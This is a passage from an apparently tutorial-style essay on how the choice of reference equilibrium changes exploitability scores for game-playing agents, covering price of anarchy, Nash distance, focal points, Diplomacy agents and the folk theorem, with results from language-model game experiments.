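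Two players cannot both meet the own-best standard. Each would need to earn 1, for a total of 2, but no outcome has a total above 1.25. When two agents play each other, their scores under this standard therefore add up to at least 0.75. The own-worst standard is too low, because it requires only 0.25 from each player, or 0.5 in total, while the players get at least 0.667 between them at every Nash equilibrium. An evaluator who uses either standard for both roles compares the pair with a combination of payoffs that no single equilibrium provides.

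If welfare is the sum of payoffs, the mixed equilibrium is the worst, with a total of 0.667 against 1.25 for each pure equilibrium. If welfare is the lower of the two payoffs, the pure equilibria tie for worst, and the agent's *R* could be 0.25 or 1. A correlated equilibrium can pay each player less than the mixed one does. Suppose a signal tells both players to dare half the time, and otherwise tells one of them, chosen at random, to yield while the other dares. A player told to dare faces a yielding opponent with probability 1/3, so daring and yielding pay the same. A player told to yield knows that the opponent will dare, so yielding is best. Neither player can gain by disobeying the signal, and each gets 0.3125 on average, compared with 0.333 in the mixed equilibrium.

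### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Computer scientists face a similar choice when they study how much selfish users harm a shared system. In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed using the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome that anyone could impose, which researchers call the **price of anarchy**. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues call the corresponding ratio for the best equilibrium the **price of stability**.

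The best and worst equilibria can have very different costs. Suppose ten users need to connect the same two points, and users of a link split its cost equally. One link costs 10 and the other costs 1.1. If everyone uses the cheap link, each pays 0.11. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who switched alone would pay 1.1. Both arrangements are therefore equilibria. The price of stability is 1 because the best equilibrium is also the best outcome, and the price of anarchy is 10/1.1, or about 9.1. A user who pays 1 has an exploitability of 0 if the reference is the expensive equilibrium and 0.89 if it is the cheap one.

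Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, explain when each ratio is useful. A price of anarchy close to 1 guarantees that selfish behavior does little harm at any equilibrium. The price of stability makes sense when a designer can propose an arrangement that users then accept or abandon, as with a network protocol, because the designer would naturally propose the best equilibrium. Roughgarden and Tardos also mention analyzing a "typical" equilibrium, but such an analysis is hard to define usefully, and nobody had done one successfully at the time.

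Measuring exploitability against the worst equilibrium makes an agent look good, because its payoff is compared with a low reference payoff. The worst equilibrium is the cautious choice for the price of anarchy, where the equilibrium itself is being evaluated against an ideal outcome. A strict evaluation of an agent needs the agent's own-best equilibrium as the reference.

The two ratios also describe the players as a group. In Chicken, the highest possible total is 1.25, and both pure equilibria reach it. If only pure equilibria count, the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1, and there is apparently nothing to worry about. Yet the agent gets four times as much at one equilibrium as at the other. (Including the mixed equilibrium lowers the price of anarchy to 0.53. With payoffs instead of costs, lower ratios are worse.)

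Even the best equilibrium can be a poor standard. In another example from Anshelevich and colleagues' paper, each user can take a private link or share a common one. Suppose again that there are ten users and that the common link costs 1.1. The private links cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. If all ten shared, each would pay 0.11, but the tenth user can pay 0.10 by leaving. The remaining nine would then pay 0.122 each, so the ninth user leaves for a link that costs 0.111, and so on until everyone has left. The only equilibrium costs 2.93 in total instead of 1.1, and a user who pays for a private link scores 0 because there is no other equilibrium to use as the reference. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that no such network does worse than examples of this kind. With ten users, the best equilibrium never costs more than 2.93 times the optimum.

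Equilibria with particular properties can also be hard to find. Anshelevich and colleagues show that deciding whether one of these networks has an equilibrium below a given cost is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large cases. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that in two-player games generally, linear programming finds a player's maximin strategy efficiently, but checking whether a game has equilibria with certain natural properties is NP-hard. In a large game, an evaluator may be able to compute the security value, which is a lower bound on every equilibrium payoff, but not the own-worst equilibrium.

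### The case for a lenient standard

A positive score against the own-worst reference means the agent earns less than its role gets at every equilibrium, including the worst one for that role, so nobody can dismiss the result by arguing for a different equilibrium.

In two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, an agent with a positive score has earned less than it could have guaranteed itself, because the own-worst payoff always equals the security value. If the player's safest strategy is mixed, it guarantees exactly what the player earns at the mixed equilibrium, by Tennenholtz's result. If the safest strategy is a single move, the most damaging reply to it forms an equilibrium with it. Otherwise the player's other move would do better against that reply, and mixing in a little of that move would raise the guarantee. In larger games the two values can differ, as in the three-by-three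 game from the first section.

This standard does catch some badly designed agents. Suppose an agent in Chicken yields or dares with equal probability. A best responder dares, which earns 0.5, compared with 0.375 for yielding. The agent then gets 0.25 when it yields and nothing when it dares, so it averages 0.125. Its own-worst exploitability is 0.125 against either test opponent. It would do better against a best responder by always yielding, and much better by always daring. The agent dares too rarely to make a best responder yield, so it crashes whenever it dares. If it dared slightly more than two-thirds of the time, the best responder would yield and the agent would earn about 0.83.

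### Accepting the worst terms every time

The obvious objection is that an agent that always yields has zero exploitability under this measure, even though its opponent dares in every game and gets 1 to the agent's 0.25. Many people want a measure that would identify such an agent as exploitable. DiGiovanni and Tewari's example of an exploitable player is one that yields to an opponent committed to daring, and they design a learning algorithm to discourage such commitments. They take the coin toss as the fair outcome. Relative to it, the yielding agent loses 0.375 and its opponent gains 0.375, so the agent is also exploited in the ordinary sense of the word.

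In the asymmetric concert game, giving in looks even better. The own-worst equilibrium is the mixed one, which pays Column 0.67. If Column always gives in and plays B, it earns 1 against a best responder, so its score is −0.33. Column appears to beat the reference only because the players sometimes choose different concerts at the mixed equilibrium, which lowers the reference payoff. If the evaluator counts only pure equilibria, the score is 0. Roughgarden and Tardos observe that researchers usually leave mixed equilibria out of the price of stability, since it is unclear how a designer could propose one as a single outcome. An evaluator who uses the own-worst reference should state whether mixed equilibria count.

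Some real agents always yield. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open-weight language models play five games against one another, with 300 single-round games for each matchup. In Chicken, the 3-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of IBM's Granite 4.1 never dared, while the 8-billion-parameter version dared 96% of the time. Affonso found that 20 of 25 models had a risk-taking index below 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The index combines two versions of Chicken with signaling and cheap-talk games, so it doesn't measure daring alone, but it does suggest that many models are cautious.

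The two Granite models that never dared also had the highest average payoffs in Chicken, at 87.5 and 87.3 on a scale from the game's worst payoff (0) to its best (100). The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 69.6, the lowest of the ten. Yielding was therefore a good strategy in that group of models, none of which could see earlier rounds and learn to take advantage of it. Exploitability is meant to measure what happens when an opponent does learn. An agent that always yields gets its worst equilibrium payoff against an opponent who knows this, and an evaluator who uses that equilibrium as the reference will measure no shortfall.

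### Using whichever equilibrium is closest

Another lenient approach is to use the **nearest equilibrium**, the one closest to how the players actually behaved. This is reasonable if the question is whether play has settled into some equilibrium, because then it doesn't matter which one. It is much less useful as a standard for payoffs, because an agent already at an equilibrium is compared with its own payoff. In Chicken, an agent that always yields is at an equilibrium with a best responder that dares, so *R* = 0.25 and the agent scores 0. An agent that always dares is also at an equilibrium with its best responder, so *R* = 1 and it scores 0 too, even though its payoff is four times as large.

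The same thing happens whenever an agent's fixed move belongs to a strict equilibrium and the test opponent plays the best reply to it. In the Stag Hunt, always-stag and always-hare both score 0 against a best responder. As with other agent-specific references, the score can't be used to rank the agents.

A hostile opponent moves play away from the pure equilibria. In Chicken, if both players always dare, the nearest equilibrium is the mixed one, where each dares two-thirds of the time. Then *R* = 1/3, and the daring agent scores 0.333.

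Which equilibrium is nearest also depends on how the evaluator measures distance. Suppose two agents always yield to each other and earn 0.5 each. The evaluator measures each player's distance from an equilibrium by summing the absolute differences between how often the player made each move and how often it would at that equilibrium. At either pure equilibrium, one player's distance is 0 and the other's is 2. At the mixed equilibrium, both distances are 4/3. If the evaluator averages the two distances, the pure equilibria tie as nearest, with an average of 1, and *R* could be 0.25 or 1. If the evaluator takes the larger distance, the mixed equilibrium is nearest and *R* = 0.333. An agent's score is therefore −0.25 or 0.5 with the average and −0.167 with the larger distance, even though the choice between them has nothing to do with payoffs.

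### "Nash distance" in four language models

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, give a good example of what using the nearest equilibrium can hide. They measured how far the frequencies of the players' moves were from those of an equilibrium, and took the smallest distance when a game had several equilibria. This "Nash distance" is 0 if the frequencies match an equilibrium exactly, and at most 2. It isn't an exploitability score, because it measures behavior rather than payoffs, but it also uses the nearest equilibrium as the reference.

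They tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Battle of the Sexes, the Stag Hunt and matching pennies. Each run lasted 50 rounds. Llama-3-8B played a copy of itself in 15 runs of each game, and each of the other models did so in 10. The researchers also tested every pairing of different models in both seat orders, 12 in all, with 10 runs per pairing in each game. The results below come from prompts that asked for a one-word answer without reasoning.

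In their Battle of the Sexes, both players get 0 if they choose differently. If both choose opera, the player in seat A gets 2 and the player in seat B gets 1. If both choose football, the payoffs are reversed. Average Nash distances were close to zero, so by this measure the models played almost perfectly. The average was 0.07 or less in eleven of the twelve pairings of different models and 0.18 in the other, which had Llama-3-70B in seat A and Qwen2.5-32B in seat B.

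The round-by-round records, however, show that eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on opera, which seat A prefers, whichever models were playing. The partial exception was Qwen2.5-72B in seat A with Qwen2.5-32B in seat B. The prompt correctly told the player in seat B that it would earn more from football. If a pair always chooses opera, the player in seat B earns 50 points over 50 rounds and its partner earns 100. The Nash distance is 0, and it would also be 0 if they always chose football.

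Subtracting payoffs gives very different results for that seat B player depending on the reference. Its average loss per round against its actual partner is 0 with the nearest equilibrium, 0.5 with a fair coin toss between opera and football, and 1 with its own-best equilibrium. Its own-worst equilibrium is the mixed one, which gives a payoff of 0.67, so the player comes out 0.33 ahead of that reference.

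The models may not have been deferring to seat A. Opera was also the first option in the prompt, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge that their Battle of the Sexes results cannot separate a preference for seat A's outcome from a preference for the first label. Reversing the order of the options might not be enough to separate them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a bias toward the action labeled A that persisted when A was no longer listed first, and models may also favor the word "opera" wherever it appears. A better test would vary the words, their order and the seat that benefits. Affonso randomized the labels and their order, using neutral pairs of letters such as J and F.

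Whatever the cause, the player in seat B earned less, and the evaluator needs a measure that shows it. Nash distance can also miss a total failure to coordinate. In one test, Qwen2.5-32B played Battle of the Sexes against a copy of itself, always giving its most probable answer instead of sampling. Both copies alternated between opera and football, but out of step, so they mismatched in all 50 rounds and earned nothing. Their Nash distance was only 0.333 because each chose opera half the time, and the nearest equilibrium is the mixed one, where the player in seat A chooses opera two-thirds of the time and the player in seat B one-third.

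Two players who took turns perfectly, choosing opera together and then football together, would have the same frequencies as the mismatched players and therefore the same distance of 0.333, but they would earn 1.5 each per round. Under Nash distance, fair turn-taking scores no better than constant failure to coordinate, and worse than always giving seat A its preferred outcome. Comparing payoffs would at least distinguish turn-taking from constant failure. With the mixed equilibrium as the reference, the mismatched players each earn 0.67 less per round than the equilibrium payoff, and the players who take turns each earn 0.83 more.

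This weakness also appears in games with only one equilibrium. In matching pennies, that equilibrium is for both players to choose heads and tails with equal probability. In the tests without sampling, copies of Llama-3-70B and of Qwen2.5-72B alternated between heads and tails in step, so the player who wins when the coins match won all 50 rounds. The Nash distance was still 0, because both players chose each side half the time. The loser averaged −1 per round, 1 below the game's value of 0, so an evaluator who compared payoffs would have noticed the problem immediately.

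The measure can also mislead in the other direction. The three larger models always cooperated when they played copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which put them at the maximum distance of 2. But each earned 3 per round, which is 2 more than the one-round equilibrium, mutual defection, pays.

Using the nearest equilibrium does not guarantee a good result either. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 two-by-two games with random payoffs and neutral labels, and had each model play a copy of itself. Closeness to any equilibrium counted, but Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.1 of one in only 42% of the games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none.

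## What happens when the reference is the equilibrium people or agents expect?

A **focal equilibrium** is the one players expect each other to choose because it stands out, through labels, symmetry, precedent or convention. For example, most pairs of language models settled on opera in the Battle of the Sexes games, where a player who expects the other to choose opera gains nothing by choosing football. When the focal equilibrium is the reference, an evaluator measures an agent's loss against the payoff the agent could reasonably have expected.

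The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He also asked people to call heads or tails, trying to match a partner, and 36 of 42 called heads. Any other place or call would have worked equally well if both people had chosen it. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* quotes Schelling as writing that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key".

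Schelling also tried a version in which the players' interests conflicted. If both called heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2. If both called tails, A got $2 and B got $3. If they called differently, neither got anything. Most players still called heads, including 16 of 22 A players and 15 of 22 B players, so most B players went for the smaller prize. Pairing these players at random would produce a match 58% of the time.

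### Moving the reference by changing the labels

Schelling's payoffs are the same as those in the symmetric concert game, so we can use them to see how a label affects *R*. Suppose Row and Column each press a left or a right button. Row gets 3 and Column gets 2 if both press left, Row gets 2 and Column gets 3 if both press right, and both get 0 otherwise. The agent plays Row and always presses right. The evaluator labels one button "heads" and the other "tails", and treats the heads equilibrium as focal.

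| Button marked "heads" | *R* for Row | Score against a best responder | Score against a partner who presses "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Right | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A best responder presses right in both cases, so the agent earns 2 each time. But its exploitability falls from 1 to 0 when the evaluator swaps the stickers. The references based on welfare, risk or the worst case would not change, because they depend only on payoffs. Harsanyi and Selten even required that renaming the moves make no difference.

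An agent that reads the stickers and always presses "heads" would press left in the first case and right in the second. Against either partner, it would earn 3 in the first case and 2 in the second, and it would score 0 every time.

### What the agent could have expected

The last column of the table contains the best argument for a focal reference. If an agent's partners all follow a convention, ignoring it lowers the agent's payoff, by 3 in the first row. Most of this loss doesn't show up against a best-responding test opponent, because that opponent adapts to whatever the agent does. To measure how an agent will do among strangers, an evaluator therefore needs both a reference based on the convention and a partner who follows it.

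The weakness of the argument is that people can reasonably expect to be treated badly. If the left button is labeled "heads" and everyone presses it, Column gets 2 in every game, Row gets 3, and Column's exploitability is 0. In Chicken, an agent whose opponents all expect it to yield has a reference payoff of 0.25, the same as at its own-worst equilibrium. An opponent who builds a reputation for daring can therefore lower the reference payoff that an evaluator uses for its victims.

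### How well labels work

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested Schelling's idea more formally. They asked some people to answer questions such as "name a flower", and asked others to try to give the same answer as an unknown partner. Answers were more concentrated among those trying to match, so they were not just reporting their own favorites.

Nicholas Bardsley and the same three researchers later ran a version in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with about 50 people in each city choosing from lists. Some people picked freely, some guessed what a partner would pick, and some tried to coordinate. The researchers measured agreement with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen people gave the same answer. If *m*ⱼ of *n* people chose option *j*,

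coordination index = the sum over all options of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalized index that is about 1 if people choose at random. With five options, it is 5 if everyone agrees. In Nottingham, the average was 1.20 for picking, 1.98 for guessing and 2.18 for coordinating. In Amsterdam, the averages were 1.12, 1.27 and 1.85.

In all these tasks, matching on one answer paid as much as matching on another. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked what happens when it doesn't. In one set of games, two players chose X or Y and earned money only if they matched. X was the more prominent label. Each group of subjects played with different payoffs. van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated these games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg,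 who each played all of them. The percentages are the share of all possible pairings that would match:

| Payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Crawford and colleagues | van Elten and Penczynski |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5, 5.1 | 5.1, 5 | 38% | 49% |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 46% | 49% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 47% | 50% |

A difference of 0.1 was enough to bring coordination down to chance or below. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* found that larger prizes increased coordination on the prominent label when payoffs were symmetric but had no effect when they were asymmetric.

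### Two theories of what players are thinking

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory of team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?", looks for a rule that would produce a match if both players followed it, and follows it. "Choose the most prominent label" is such a rule. It works equally well when one player gets 5 and the other 5.1, so team reasoning alone doesn't easily explain why coordination collapses with those payoffs.

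Crawford and colleagues proposed a form of level-*k* reasoning instead. A level-0 player acts on whatever stands out, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. When the payoffs are symmetric, the label stands out and everyone chooses X. When they are asymmetric, the larger payoff stands out, so a level-0 Row chooses Y and a level-0 Column chooses X. A level-1 Row expects X and so chooses X, while a level-1 Column expects Y and so chooses Y. Two players at the same level therefore never match, which is how coordination can fall below 50%.

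Van Elten and Penczynski tested the theories by having students work in pairs and write messages to persuade their partners. Three assistants then classified the reasoning in the messages, looking in particular at what students assumed an unsophisticated player would do. In the symmetric game, students assumed in 48 of 56 relevant messages that such a player would favor X. In the three asymmetric games, students mentioned a preference for either label in between 5 and 9 of about 92 messages, and assumed in between 69 and 75 that the player would go for the higher payoff. Team reasoning based on labels was common in the symmetric games and rare in the asymmetric X-Y games.

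### Labels fail where the choice matters

The experiments show that people expect X when both players get 5 for matching on X and 5 for matching on Y, but an evaluator who mistakenly used Y as the reference would get the same *R*. Using labels to choose the reference can change *R* only if the equilibria pay the agent's role different amounts. If the players also prefer different equilibria, as they do in most situations where one player might exploit another, people can no longer rely on labels to predict which equilibrium will be played.

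In the game with payoffs of 5 and 10, Row's reference payoff is 5 if X is focal. But pairing van Elten and Penczynski's students at random would give Row about 3.55 on average, because half the pairs would fail to match. The average Row player would then have an exploitability of 1.45, even though nobody took advantage of Row. The mixed equilibrium gives Row 3.33, which is much closer to what Row could have expected, but no label makes that equilibrium focal.

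Unequal payoffs alone don't cause the trouble. One player can earn more than the other at every equilibrium without the two disagreeing about which equilibrium is better. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, separated inequality from conflict of interest and found that inequality didn't stop people from using labels to coordinate successfully.

Some cues also help players with conflicting interests coordinate better than a bare letter does. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which two players claimed disks on a board. Players coordinated more often when each disk was clearly nearer to one of them, though conflicting interests still reduced their success. The researchers then tried hiding the conflict. Players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than those who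 knew both players' payoffs. Players who didn't know the exact payoffs at all did better, but still not as well as players whose interests agreed.

### Symmetry as a focal point

If two players are in the same position, an outcome that treats them alike may stand out even without a label. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden tested games in which two players each chose one of three options and earned something only if both chose the same one. Isoni and colleagues report that 69% of people chose the third option in a game where the options paid (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9), but only 5.6% chose the third option in another game, where it paid (9, 8).

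Swapping the players' roles in the first game turns (10, 9) into (9, 10) and vice versa, but leaves (9, 9) unchanged. The third option is the only one without a mirror image, so both players can single it out, and *R* is 9 for each. In the second game, swapping roles turns (9, 8) into (8, 9), which isn't one of the options, so the game is no longer symmetric and each option differs from the other two in its own way. That may not be the whole explanation, because the third option also now pays Column less than either alternative.

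Asymmetric games in general have this problem. In the asymmetric concert game, BB gives payoffs of 4 and 1, and SS gives 2 and 2. One player may notice the equal payoffs at SS and the other the higher total at BB, much as different welfare functions gave these equilibria different rankings. The payoffs at SS also stop being equal if the evaluator changes the units of one player's payoffs.

Choosing an equilibrium by symmetry can also lead to a bad one. In Chicken, the only symmetric Nash equilibrium is the mixed one. In the version with payoffs between 0 and 1, each player's expected payoff at that equilibrium is 1/3, less than the 0.5 each would get if both yielded.

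### Conventions belong to a population

When neither payoffs nor symmetry determines which equilibrium players expect, they may learn a convention from experience, and separate groups can learn different ones. Diplomacy is the clearest case in AI research. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers, and anyone who controls 18 wins. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must form alliances through their moves.

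The first deep-learning agents for this game imitated people. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained one, DipNet, on more than 150,000 human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, instead trained their agent, DORA, entirely through self-play. They then placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. A win counts as 100% and a draw splits that among the survivors, so seven equally good players average 14.3%.

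The seven seats' scores always add up to 100%, so the average payoff per seat is 14.3% at every equilibrium, and we can use it as *R*. The opponents here played as they had learned to play and were neither best-responding nor hostile.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score | *R* minus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% | −35.1 |
| DipNet | SearchBot | 0.8% | 13.5 |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 3.3 |
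| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% | 13.2 |
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% | 6.8 |
| DORA, second run | DORA | 3.2% | 11.1 |

SearchBot, which combined human data with search, was better than DipNet. It did very well among DipNets, while DipNet did terribly among SearchBots. A difference in skill is a less likely explanation for the other four results, because both agents in each pairing did worse than average when outnumbered. It is especially unlikely for the two DORA runs, which used the same training method and differed only in their random seeds.

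Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs had settled on incompatible equilibria. In Diplomacy, one unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly. Players can coordinate their orders in many ways, each of which may be stable, but an agent that has learned one way will fail among players who use another. An evaluator who tested DORA only among human-like agents might conclude that those agents had exploited it, even though nobody had trained them to do so.

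The starting point of training seems to influence which convention an agent learns. Bakhtin and colleagues used a similar method to train an agent that started from human data, and it scored 36.3% among SearchBots but only 3.2% among DORAs. In a two-player version of the game, where all equilibria have the same payoffs, DORA beat top human players without needing human conventions, scoring 78% on average.

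Later work kept the agents close to human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that searches for good moves but subtracts a penalty for departing from a model of human behavior. In simplified form, the agent chooses a policy π to maximize

expected payoff − λ × (the divergence of π from the human model).

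With λ = 0 the agent ignores human conventions, and with a very large λ it just imitates people. Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

### What stands out to language models

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) studies whether language models share people's focal points. It defines a **salience function** *S*, which assigns each equilibrium *e* a number for how much it stands out to a player. The focal equilibrium is the one with the highest *S*(*e*). Two players with different salience functions may not share a focal equilibrium. They can still agree if only one equilibrium has no symmetric counterpart, or if several have none but both players rank the same one of those first.

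An evaluator who uses a focal reference therefore assumes a particular *S*. To compare people's and models' salience functions, Aharon and colleagues gave models the 28 questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham, asking each one 90 times with the options in different orders. Their main analysis pooled seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. These models were competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people clearly did better in Nottingham when guessing or coordinating. Models from the same family agreed with each other more often. In Nottingham, the normalized index for coordinating was 2.50 among the Llama models and 2.14 among the Qwen models, compared with 2.18 among people.

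People and models can reach similar index values by choosing different answers. One question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to coordinate mostly chose Florida, for an index of 2.88. Models tended to choose whichever option came first. When the researchers recommended picking the odd one out, models favored Ontario, the only place outside the United States, and reached an index of 2.86. Models then matched one another almost as well as people did, but a model that chose Ontario would fail to match a human partner who chose Florida.

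On another question, people agreed strongly on "win money", with an index of 4.33, which means two people would match 87% of the time. Models most often chose "win chocolate", or "win nothing" when told to pick the odd one out. Mixing people's answers with those GPT-oss-120B gave under the standard prompt lowered the normalized index for coordinating by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

Asking a model to reason longer didn't reliably help. Telling it that both players came from Nottingham usually helped, although GPT-oss-120B sometimes gave that detail too much weight. Given a choice of 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, it often picked 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. People trying to guess a partner's choice mostly picked 2000.

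Aharon and colleagues also used a game with conflicting interests, the Bargaining Table. Two players see disks on a board, and each separately assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. In one game, Blue is closer to two disks worth 3 each, and Yellow is closer to three disks worth 3, 1 and 2. Every way of agreeing on all five disks is an equilibrium, so there are 32 pure equilibria, and Blue's payoff ranges from 0 to 12. If the focal rule gives each disk to the closer player, *R* is 6 for both.

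Suppose Blue claims everything. A best responder gives in and Blue earns 12, for an exploitability of −6. A partner who follows the closeness rule doesn't give in, so Blue gets its own two disks but loses 1.2 on the others. Blue then earns 4.8, for an exploitability of 1.2.

The human players in the data were less strict about closeness. Over ten games against their recorded choices, an agent that followed the rule in the first player's seat earned 31.7, a language model 29.1, and an agent that claimed everything 37.5. People facing that greedy agent ended up with −11.1, while people in the same seat facing other people earned 27.6.

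## What happens in repeated games, where almost any payoff can be an equilibrium payoff?

The greedy agent in the Bargaining Table played against recorded choices, which could not react to it. When the same players meet many times, each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. Threats of punishment make many more arrangements stable, so an evaluator has many more equilibrium payoffs to choose *R* from. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only possible *R* is 1 if the game is played once, but *R* can be almost anything from 1 to 4.33 if the game is repeated.

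### The folk theorem

In a repeated game, the players play the same one-shot game round after round and see each other's past moves. Their payoffs here are averages per round. According to the **folk theorem**, a combination of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if the players care enough about future rounds and two conditions hold:

- The payoffs are feasible, meaning that they are a weighted average of the outcomes of the one-shot game.
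- Every player gets more than its security value. (With three or more players, the relevant minimum is the lowest payoff that the others can hold a player to, which may be higher.)

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result before anyone published a proof. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published a widely used version in 1986.

To see why, suppose the players settle on a sequence of moves that produces the desired average payoffs. If one player deviates, the other switches to a strategy that holds the deviator to its security value. The deviator gains a limited amount in one round and loses something in every later round, so a patient player won't deviate. As in one-shot games, no equilibrium can give a player less than its security value.

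In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard strategy of this kind is **grim trigger**, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If another round follows with probability δ, two grim-trigger players each expect a total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more.

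*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to prove that any outcome everyone prefers to a one-shot equilibrium can be an equilibrium outcome of the repeated game. It also notes that defection by everyone remains an equilibrium. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves an approximate folk theorem for language models that advise populations of clients, where a model that departs from the plan too often triggers a punishment lasting a fixed number of rounds.

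### From 1 to 4.33 in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The lower end of the range is mutual defection, which pays 1. To find the upper end, suppose the opponent always cooperates, while the agent defects in a share *t* of rounds. The agent averages 3 + 2*t* and the opponent averages 3 − 3*t*. The opponent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so it will keep cooperating only if 3 − 3*t* ≥ 1, or *t* ≤ 2/3. The upper end is therefore the agent's payoff at *t* = 2/3, which is 13/3, or about 4.33.

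In this arrangement, the agent repeatedly cooperates for one round and then defects for two. The opponent keeps cooperating because the agent would otherwise defect forever. When the agent averages exactly 4.33 per round, the opponent does no better than it would by refusing the arrangement, so if the players discount the future even slightly, the agent has to accept a little less.

| Game | One-shot equilibrium payoffs | Range in the repeated game |
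|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 to 4.33 |
| Stag Hunt | 2, 2.67, 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Chicken, with payoffs from 0 to 1 | 0.25, 0.33, 1 | 0.25 to 1 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 |

In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, repetition fills the gaps between the one-shot equilibrium payoffs but doesn't widen their range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it expands a single equilibrium payoff into a range that covers two-thirds of the distance between the game's lowest and highest payoffs.

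The range of equilibrium payoffs depends on what the players know about when the game ends. If both know which round of a Prisoner's Dilemma is the last, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start. This backward induction leaves 1 as the only equilibrium payoff. But Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that if the one-shot game has equilibria with different payoffs, players can often sustain other outcomes for a known number of rounds by threatening to play a bad equilibrium at the end.

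### Three strategies across the range

A patient best responder defects against always-defect and always-cooperate, but cooperates with tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

| Agent | Earns per round | Score if *R* = 1 | Score if *R* = 3 | Score if *R* = 4.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.33 |
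| Tit-for-tat | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1.33 |

Always-cooperate is exploitable at every *R* in the range, because it earns less than its security value. Always-defect is unexploitable only if *R* is exactly 1. Tit-for-tat earns 3, so it is exploitable only if *R* is above 3. The ranking never changes, but depending on *R*, an evaluator could report either that two of the three strategies are safe or that all three are exploitable.

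Mutual cooperation maximizes the sum, the minimum and the product of the players' gains, so a welfare-based reference gives *R* = 3. It isn't payoff-dominant, however, because each player would prefer an equilibrium that favors itself. With *R* = 4.33, an agent can score close to 0 only by making the opponent accept almost nothing beyond its security value. Two agents cannot both do this, because their combined payoff would have to be close to 8.67 and no outcome gives a total above 6.

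Tit-for-tat's score also depends on how patient the test opponent is. If δ is 0.6, grim trigger can still sustain mutual cooperation, so *R* = 3 remains available. But a best responder to tit-for-tat alternates between defecting and cooperating, which earns an average of 3.125 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Tit-for-tat gets 1.875, so its exploitability with *R* = 3 rises from 0 to 1.125. Steady cooperation is a best reply to tit-for-tat only if δ is at least 2/3.

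### A measure that fixes the reference at mutual defection

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) proposed an early measure of exploitability for learned agents. One of its test games was Coins, in which two players move around a five-by-five board where coins of two colors appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points.

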